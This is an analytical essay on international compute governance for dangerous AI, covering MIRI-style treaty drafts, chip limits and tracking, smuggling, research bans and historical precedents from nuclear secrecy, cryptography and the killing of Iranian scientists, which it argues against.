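A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice, but the draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country. At that rate, foreign inspectors would need about five years to visit the hundred or so sites flagged in the earlier example. The council that governs the agreement could raise the limit, and a country's own police could search much faster if their government wanted the search to succeed.

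An accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that failed, other members could impose sanctions, ban visas, freeze assets or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, the draft permits cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that used force would have to say publicly what it had attacked and what would make it stop, and it could not use the threat as an excuse to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

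Members of the agreement would have consented in advance to what might be done to them, which answers one objection to MAIM. Countries outside it would not have consented, and the draft relies on the right of self-defence to justify attacks on them. That would raise the same legal doubts as any other preventive strike.

The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself, so the ultimate check on each would still be the other's willingness to act alone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, instead has a council of 15 that approves inspections by majority vote. That would make it harder for a great power to protect itself from inspection, and probably harder to persuade one to join.

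Scher and colleagues point out that gathering chips at a few known sites makes them easier to watch and strike, which strengthens deterrence by denial. For large clusters, the agreement would preserve the conditions MAIM depends on. Supporters of MAIM could reasonably see it as the verifiable regime they hope to reach.

### The sixteen-chip limit

A builder could stay just under the cluster limit and train slowly, but this would take long enough to deter most people. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50 per cent of peak speed and a less precise number format, which lets the chips run faster.

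But the limit holds only if methods don't improve. The draft uses the older estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, while the central estimate from Ho and colleagues is sixfold. The table applies both rates to a result that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins.

| Years later | FLOP needed at 3x a year | Time on 16 H100s at 3x | Time on 16 H100s at 6x |
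|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 200 days | 50 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 8 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days | 1.4 days |

At the slower rate, the run drops below 10^22 FLOP soon after the fourth year, and the builder no longer has to report it. At the sixfold yearly rate, this happens after about two and a half years.

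A patient builder would never need to start a five-year run. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, it could wait eighteen months, train for eleven months with the improved methods, and finish about two and a half years after the agreement began.

A fixed cap therefore gets looser every year. The draft allows officials to lower it, and the head of the coalition's technical body could do so immediately for up to thirty days. But keeping the same margin for four years would require cutting the cluster limit 81-fold, from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would begin to cover gaming computers.

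Scher and colleagues accept this. They think that, with such progress, any verification system short of a draconian one would last only a few years, so they also want to restrict research into more efficient methods. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 20 per cent a year, the run would take about 25 years to fall below the reporting threshold, rather than four.

They also concede that an approach other than today's machine learning would probably need far less compute, and that the agreement "would not be robust" to such an approach succeeding. If Byrnes's guess of about 10^21 FLOP is right, a builder could train a brain-like AI without exceeding the cluster limit or reaching the threshold for reporting a training run.

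### Countries that stay outside

MIRI argues in an essay that a coalition controlling chips, factories and access to cloud computing doesn't need every country to join. It was responding to a common objection to such agreements, that some countries would refuse to join and carry on. The coalition could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, check that they weren't renting its chips for forbidden training, and ban imports of their AI services. It would give members access to its computing clusters and help poorer ones with the costs of monitoring. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could sabotage the project or seize its hardware.

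Leaving would be difficult too. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and help neutralise its own large clusters before it left. It could still face attack afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.

This is a good argument about frontier projects. If China, the United States and their close allies all took part, it is hard to see where anyone else would get 100,000 new chips. The argument is weaker for small projects, because a country that wanted only a thousand chips might already have them.

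MIRI expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete, and Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. But better methods can more than make up for the losses. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that a fifth of a hoard's chips fail each year. After five years, a hoard of 3,000 would still have about 1,000 working chips. If methods improved threefold a year, each of those chips could do the work of 243 at the start, giving the hoard about 80 times its original capability. At this failure rate, the hoard would become less capable only if methods improved by less than 25 per cent a year.

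MIRI acknowledges that research outside the coalition could shrink the cluster a builder needs and, at the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in compute. It thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. That estimate seems reasonable if progress depends on large experiments, but not if it depends on an idea that somebody could test on a small machine.

The argument also depends heavily on China joining. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He argues against new American controls by comparing them with the satellite export rules of 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to advertise satellites with no American parts. Under a joint agreement, inspectors would check Huawei's factories along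 with everyone else's. If the United States acts alone, tighter controls may help create a supply of chips that it can't monitor.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

No such agreement is close. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and the US legislation that is furthest along has the much narrower purpose of stopping smugglers from taking American chips to China.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate later included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Congress was still considering the act on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress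 eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require some means of detecting whether exported chips had been diverted, which could be an electronic location check or a periodic audit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. The bill would not force companies to build in tracking hardware or a remote off switch, and the commerce secretary could waive some of its rules. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft left out all consumer hardware.

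The electronic check relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted server at a known place that sends a signal to a chip, which returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in or whether it is training a forbidden model.

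A chip that never goes online can't respond. The lack of a response would be a reason to investigate, but somebody would have to visit the chip's last known address to find out whether it had broken, been sold or was being used in a secret project.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could certainly do it (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but around the start of December it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This suggests that location checks are practical, at least where the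 owner cooperates.

Remote disabling is further off. Reuters reported that in 2025 Foster planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act would only help to locate them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) says Foster intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify its operating licence before it could connect.

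Smuggling shows how hard it is to recover chips once they are sold. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports them legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A researcher quoted in Transformer says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight networks that have done deals worth over $100 million each. At the 2025 price, $100 million buys about 3,200 H100s, enough for three projects that use a thousand chips each.

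Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. According to Infobae, Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That may be true for the frontier race, but if a thousand chips were enough for a dangerous system, even the lower estimate would supply a hundred projects, and even an honestly kept register would not list their chips.

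The Senate has also passed a bill to pay people who report smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. This may help more than it seems, because a good tip can greatly narrow a search.

Builders can also rent chips. The Standard reports that Chinese companies get around the export rules by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and another pending bill would let the Commerce Department regulate this. Location checks don't help here, because the chips are in places where they are allowed to be.

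### Collecting chips after a breakthrough

Governments might prefer to wait until someone discovers a dangerous method and then collect the hardware, since controls are expensive and the discovery may never happen. Suppose a researcher publishes a way to build a dangerous system with 10^24 FLOP, and governments agree the same day to bring every cluster under control. The timetable in MIRI's draft gives a rough idea of whether they would finish before someone built the system.

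| Size of cluster | When authorities should have registered them | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's assumptions | The same at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | day 10 | 12 days | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | day 100 | 117 days | 289 days |
| 16 H100s | year 2 | 2 years | 5 years |

On this timetable, the authorities would reach each size of cluster just about in time. But it assumes that governments were tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s before the agreement began, and watching those above 10,000 especially closely. Governments that had waited for the breakthrough would first have to find the clusters. If finding the thousand-chip clusters took 60 days, each could complete two runs at the slower speed in that time.

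Even with preparation, the timetable looks optimistic. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how easily anyone could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to register them all.

Satellites and power records can help find clusters of 10,000 chips, but to find clusters of a hundred, Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, inspections, interviews, undercover operations and watching the black market. They would also offer to buy chips or subsidise owners' electricity. Buying the whole stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 price would cost roughly $600 billion, though governments could leave most of the chips with the companies that own them.

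These methods work much better if governments have been using them for years. Investigators can use a register to see which chips are missing, instead of having to reconstruct years of sales through companies that may no longer exist. A chip sold today without a location check could still be working several years from now. MIRI thinks engineers could retrofit security devices within one or two years, but only if somebody is already tracking the chips.

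Legislation takes time as well. Congress had spent about 19 months on the Chip Security Act by December 2026, and the rules could take another year. Governments would move faster in an emergency, and American law already lets the government take private property if it pays for it. But a builder with a thousand chips might need only 29 days.

If governments collected chips too late, they would need much broader controls. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive than controlling training and may be much harder to verify. Seizing the original cluster would still prevent its owner from using it to run more copies or train a successor.

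Collection would be hopeless if an ordinary gaming computer were enough. A machine with between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could perform the 10^21 FLOP of Byrnes's guess in roughly three to ten months. Governments would have to search homes, and nobody keeps a register of who owns such machines. Controls set up beforehand would hardly help either, because neither MIRI's draft nor the American bill covers household computers.

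Early controls therefore make the most difference if a dangerous system needs between a hundred and several thousand chips. Above that range, authorities could probably find the clusters without much preparation. Far below it, they would have too many places to search and too little time.

### Surveillance, power and cheating

Chip controls would give governments a lot of information about other people's computing. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs could see all the code and data, which might include medical records or trade secrets. Proponents reply that access would be supervised and logged, that inspectors could not take data away, and that very few individuals own 16 H100s. This answer is reasonable for the agreement's first few years, but it becomes weaker if better methods force the limit down, because monitoring would then spread from data centres to offices and eventually to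 homes.

The agreement would also give the United States and China unusual power over everyone else. The two governments could veto changes to the limits, approve or refuse medium-sized training runs, and perhaps switch off other countries' chips. A government whose hospitals and banks ran on monitored chips might fear that either power would switch those chips off over an unrelated dispute. Scher and colleagues answer that the arrangement reflects the influence the two countries already have, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. The 15-member council in the related draft would spread power more widely but might react more slowly.

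Cheating is probably the hardest problem. A government that kept a secret project while everyone else stopped could hope for a larger lead than in an open race. MIRI's main answer is that nobody gains from superintelligence that escapes control, so a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. This works only for governments that share MIRI's view of the risk. A government that trusted its own scientists to control the system would still expect to gain by building it while its rivals had stopped.

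MIRI concedes that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it, and that other members might then abandon the agreement and race too. Large numbers of monitored chips would still exist, and a government could expel the inspectors and start training AI on those chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories, which might force a state that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think good monitoring and determined enforcement would be enough.

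To detect secret projects, they rely on each side's spies and on insiders, whom the agreement would protect and offer asylum. They expect that if countries were worried enough to sign such a treaty, plenty of people would be willing to report a violation. But they allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites, which is probably where a government would hide a thousand chips if it wanted to. They accept more automated checks instead at these sites because governments might otherwise reject the agreement.

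## Pressure on researchers and on the spread of the method

A builder with a thousand hidden chips still needs a method for making dangerous AI with them. If few or no people know such a method, governments could try to control the knowledge instead of the hardware. They could forbid the research, keep results secret, stop experts from travelling or hire them away from rivals, and some states have gone further and killed scientists.

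### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips. The restrictions cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across many sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and making or designing better AI chips. Improvements in training are covered only if they would greatly raise capability or cut the compute needed. The related treaty from If Anyone Builds It is broader, covering any gain in efficiency and any training method designed for consumer hardware. Under either text, governments could forbid researchers from searching for the kind of brain-like algorithm Byrnes describes, even on a laptop.

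Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, an international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish banned work. Each would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and give people a secure way to report dangerous discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues cite a model for severe penalties, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for some treasonous disclosures.

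They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A list of today's leading experts would probably include whoever builds the next large language model, but it could easily miss the inventor of a different kind of AI.

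Scher and colleagues are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research," but think a cap on training compute would soon fail without such restrictions. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort. But they concede that an alternative approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which would make a ban much harder to verify.

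### Enforcing a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help, from code reviews to lie detectors and sting operations. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. Inspectors could also check training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods, so that nobody could make a discovery in secret and then use it on a large cluster. But a builder who needed only a thousand hidden chips could avoid that check.

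Experiments can be even smaller. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could do that much computation in under four days. He calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable," and they would fall below the agreement's limit on unmonitored hardware.

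LLM researchers still need big clusters to find out which ideas work at scale, so a ban would probably slow the leading companies. But if a method needs little compute, a small experiment would be close to a full-scale system.

A ban could still work by persuading most people to stop. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Suppose that without a ban, it would take five years on average for someone to find a dangerous method that needs little compute. If the yearly chance of finding it were proportional to effort, the average wait would grow to between 50 and 500 years.

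That would be an enormous gain, and it is the best argument for restricting research. But mostly law-abiding researchers would stop, and those who continued might include a government's best secret team. Many researchers also duplicate one another's work, so losing nine out of ten might reduce the chance of a discovery by less than nine-tenths. Scher also expects AI systems to do most AI research eventually. A secret project with capable enough systems would then need only compute, and no law or social stigma would discourage its AI researchers.

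He also warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state that tracks thousands of scientists to prevent superintelligence can also find out which of them criticise the government.

### Fission papers in 1939 and 1940

Scientists have sometimes restricted dangerous research without any government telling them to. Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep work on uranium fission from Nazi Germany. In early 1939 Szilard realised that a splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others, which could make a bomb possible, so he asked his colleagues not to publish. Enrico Fermi, working on the same problem at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", but later agreed to delay a paper because the majority wanted to.

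Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact. They also feared losing credit and funding if others published first, and a mistaken news report had convinced them that the Americans were already releasing the main results. In April 1939 they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

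The second attempt went much better. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them, so that a committee could hold back the sensitive ones. Germany was defeating France at the time, and physicists who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier now accepted it. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

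Szilard had already persuaded some colleagues to withhold important results. One was a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

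The secrecy therefore worked best for a difficult measurement that few laboratories could make. It could not hide the general idea of a chain reaction, which had already appeared in newspapers. It also depended on a small profession that published in a few journals. AI researchers, by contrast, can post papers and code online without an editor's approval.

A sudden stop in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. If well-known AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing on a promising method, their rivals might likewise infer that they were developing it in secret.

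### Secrecy by law

After World War II, the Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret." *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including work done outside government.

In 1979 the US government used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates free speech.

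It is hard to say how much the act slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs to build one, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and a test site. A government that learned the secrets still had to get these materials and facilities. An AI builder with a thousand chips and the right method might need nothing else, so stopping the spread would depend almost entirely on secrecy.

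Cryptography, the study of codes, is a closer parallel because its discoveries are also mathematics and software. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The following year a National Security Agency employee warned the researchers' professional society that publishing such research might break arms export rules, but the researchers carried on. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests.

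In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and never charged him. The government relaxed its export rules on encryption in 1996 and again in 2000.

Scher and colleagues cite these export rules as a precedent because the rules restricted private cryptography until 1996. The precedent is partly fair, since the rules delayed the use of strong codes: for years American companies sold weaker encryption abroad. But the rules failed to stop the research, which needed little equipment and which people had strong commercial reasons to continue.

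The British government kept its own cryptography secret much more successfully. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the intelligence agency GCHQ, invented what was essentially the RSA code, later widely used on the internet. GCHQ said nothing about it publicly until 1997. But three academics in the United States independently invented the same code in 1977, so GCHQ's secrecy delayed everyone else by about four years.

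### Hiring scientists and keeping them at home

Governments can also try to control where experts work. After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers in a programme first named Project Overcast and later Paperclip. Scher and colleagues see the programme as a precedent for paying researchers well to act in a state's interest. The United States gained much expertise, but the Soviet Union recruited other German engineers and built its own missiles.

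Restrictions can drive experts away. In 1950 the United States accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. It kept him from leaving for five years, while his knowledge went out of date. After it let him go to China, he led the development of that country's first ballistic missiles.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. The International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up in Moscow, began paying them to do civilian research in 1994. It supported tens of thousands of scientists before Russia withdrew in 2015.

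Nobody can count how many scientists would have sold their skills without Western grants. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less willing. This is some evidence that the grants helped, though scientists who applied for them may already have been friendlier to the West. Money also went to many people who posed little risk. In 2007 American government auditors reviewed 97 projects in a similar programme and found that most of the scientists had never claimed any weapons experience.

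Countries can train their own experts too. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where newer nuclear programmes found their workforce if they weren't recruiting unemployed Soviet scientists.

A government could afford to pay AI researchers to do something else. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, far less than the $600 billion needed to buy up the world's AI chips. But AI researchers have plenty of other offers, unlike the Soviet scientists who accepted modest grants because their old jobs had stopped paying. A government also can't pay talented students it hasn't identified.

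### Killings of Iranian nuclear scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists, whose links to the nuclear programme varied. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived an attack and soon became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the former leader of Iran's secret weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, which usually neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. During the June 2025 war, however, Israel openly said it was killing nuclear scientists. Abbasi was among the dead, and Israel's ambassador in Paris put the total at 14 or more.

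There is little public evidence that the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists delayed the programme much. Iran continued to accumulate enriched uranium after the first four killings. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and restricting inspections. But enrichment figures don't measure work on weapon design, where a few experts may matter more. Fear may also have discouraged others from joining the programme. Still, Asculai assessed in November 2026 that Iran had the experts it needed.

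The killings before 2025 were almost certainly illegal if a state carried them out. Human rights law forbids governments to take life arbitrarily, and killing someone in another country without that country's consent violates its sovereignty. Israel could argue that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and acting in self-defence. But even in war, an attacker may not target civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, weapons research generally doesn't count as direct participation, though some of the experts it consulted wondered whether this holds in extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons scientists in the Second World War. A scientist who is also a serving military officer has less protection in wartime.

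In February 2012, a month after the fourth killing, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia, possibly in reprisal. The attack in New Delhi wounded a diplomat's wife. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

### The case against killing AI researchers

Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers among the things China might do to stop an American project. He ranks them as more extreme than covert sabotage of data centres but less extreme than missile strikes, and he doesn't recommend them. The emergency measures listed in the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* target hardware and facilities, and the treaty directs governments to minimise harm to civilians.

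The best argument for assassination is that it might prevent a catastrophe by killing a few people, while bombing or war would kill many more. But this holds only if the killer knows whose work will lead to the catastrophe. The victims would be civilians who had faced no trial. Their work might be legal in their own country, and they might believe it makes AI safer. American officials made serious mistakes about the al-Shifa factory even though they could photograph it, and they would know much less about what an unfinished idea would become.

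Killing researchers also doesn't destroy the method. If a team has found it, it is probably recorded in their notes and code, and their colleagues probably know it. If nobody has found it, killing one researcher leaves everyone else who is looking for it. The victim's colleagues might even publish the work to remove the reason for killing them.

Assassinations would also make secret projects harder to detect. Insiders are the best hope of finding a small project, and an engineer who fears foreign assassins is more likely to seek protection from their own government than to contact a foreign one. MIRI's agreement would call for governments to share information about where leading researchers live and work. No government would share this information if it might be used to choose targets.

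Any country can retaliate in kind, because AI researchers mostly live ordinary lives in large cities. The United States and China would each expose thousands of their own people to attack. Delaney warns that China may fear fierce retaliation for attacks on American AI. A campaign of murder could anger the public far more than damage to a data centre, and it might start the war it was meant to avoid.

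### Can people lose a method?

Less violent measures might delay a dangerous system for a long time if the method is hard to pass on. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and can't fully write down. If all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented," because a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old documents.

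According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. More recently, the United States struggled for years to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads, after production stopped and most of the experts left. Engineers eventually learned that the original material had depended on an impurity that its makers hadn't known was important.

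An American experiment in the 1960s gives some support to the opposite view. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. In under three years, they produced a design that experts thought would work. But they never had to build the bomb, and the physicists at Los Alamos had underestimated how hard that would be.

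The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that secrecy would keep rivals far behind in AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he argues that key ideas would leak even under security like that at Los Alamos. Scher describes algorithmic secrets as often "small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure," and sometimes rivals may only need to learn that an approach works.

### How quickly machine learning methods spread

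Several well-known cases show how long other teams took to come close to a new result:

| Original result | What others had to work from | First comparable result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI, May 2020 | a paper, but no weights or training code | OPT-175B, Meta, May 2022 (openly released) | about two years |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind, November 2020 | a short conference talk | RoseTTAFold, University of Washington, June 2021 | about seven months |
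| o1, OpenAI, September 2024 | examples of what it could do, but no method | R1, DeepSeek, January 2025 | about four months |

RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, though its developers had far less compute. Companies in China and elsewhere trained models as large as GPT-3 before Meta did, so two years is an upper estimate for GPT-3. Even so, the two unpublished methods took less time to match than the published one, probably because training GPT-3 needed much more hardware.

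These are famous successes by expert teams, and failures get less attention. The computer scientist Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code, and succeeded with about 64 per cent. He did much better when the authors answered his questions, which suggests that some of what he needed wasn't in the papers. Even with a published description of GPT-3, Meta had to restart its training run dozens of times.

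Machine learning therefore involves tacit knowledge, but people can get around much of it by copying code. A bomb builder has to machine the parts correctly every time, while someone with a working training program can run it without understanding every choice its author made. Barnett and Scher note that companies increasingly keep their methods unpublished for commercial reasons, which slows copying. But Scher thinks the open-source community is perhaps only several months behind the frontier.

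A completely new method might spread more slowly at first, because hardly anyone would have experience with it and the early code might work only when its inventors adjusted it by hand. At that stage, hiring the inventors or persuading them to stop could delay everyone else by years, unless another group was about to make the same discovery.

Once the team has reliable code, keeping it secret gets much harder. Suppose 20 people have access and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is

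0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

after one year, and about 0.13 after five. A team of five would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping the secret for five years. But a team that small might struggle to finish the work, and none of these figures includes the chance that someone else discovers the method independently, as the American academics did with Cocks's code.

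## Limiting what a cheaply trained system can do

If nobody stops a hidden team in time, it ends up with a finished model and perhaps a thousand chips. Governments would then have to limit what the team could do with them. They could deny it more hardware, protect the things it might attack, threaten retaliation if it attacked, or use the same method themselves on far more chips. These options could work because a system that takes little compute to train may still need a lot of compute to run on a large scale.

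### Copies, speed and experiments

Every running copy of a model takes up hardware, so at equal efficiency, an owner of 10 million chips can run 10,000 times as many copies as an owner of 1,000. Ten million is realistic for a large power, since the five biggest owners of AI compute, all American companies, together had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The *Compute Forecast*, published that year as part of the AI 2027 scenario, projected that the world's stock would reach 100 million by December 2027, with the two or three largest developers holding 15 to 20 per cent each.

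The number of agents (running copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves) that fit on a chip depends on the model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. Across 100 million H100-equivalents, that is about a third of an agent to two agents per chip for frontier models, and at least ten for efficient ones. A thousand chips might therefore run from a few hundred agents to tens of thousands.

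An owner with more chips can also finish work sooner. A job that takes the small builder a year would take the larger owner 53 minutes if it could be split perfectly among the extra copies. Few jobs can be, because some steps have to wait for others and laboratory work takes time, so the real advantage would be smaller.

The small builder also has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments are the bottleneck in AI research. If an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human, a company does best to run no copies of it and spend the compute on experiments. Better ideas would justify running some copies, but a builder with a thousand chips could still run only a few large experiments at a time.

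One or a few copies of the system would be enough to cause the pandemic in Byrnes's example, so a shortage of chips would do little to prevent it. A shortage would matter much more to a builder who wants to overtake a great power's scientists and weapons engineers.

### Access and performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) propose that better chips and algorithms have two effects as they make AI cheaper to train. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

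Together these effects suggest that big spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and that smaller developers will reach it after the big spenders have moved on to something better. The formula from Ho and colleagues, C = k × ln F + b, illustrates this possibility. Better methods raise b for everyone, but 10,000 times as much training compute still adds the same amount of capability, 0.168 × ln 10,000, or about 1.55, which is one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, the smaller developer would need about five years to reach the capability the larger one started with.

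A richer developer's lead shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so more spending can hardly improve them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues more broadly that each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement than the last, so "meek" models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones. If a meek model is already good enough to design a weapon, a rival's better model helps only if it can be used for defence.

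Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time. They relax this assumption mainly to allow for large companies that keep their discoveries secret, which would widen those companies' lead. A small team with a secret method would reverse that lead. By the same formula, a team with 1,000 chips would be ahead of an owner of 10 million chips if its method needed less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the owner's method did. Byrnes's guess of 10^21 FLOP is 1/500,000 of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, so on his view the theory could fail completely until the secret got out.

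The theory also has exceptions within today's methods. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount used for GPT-3 in the same period. They also note that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

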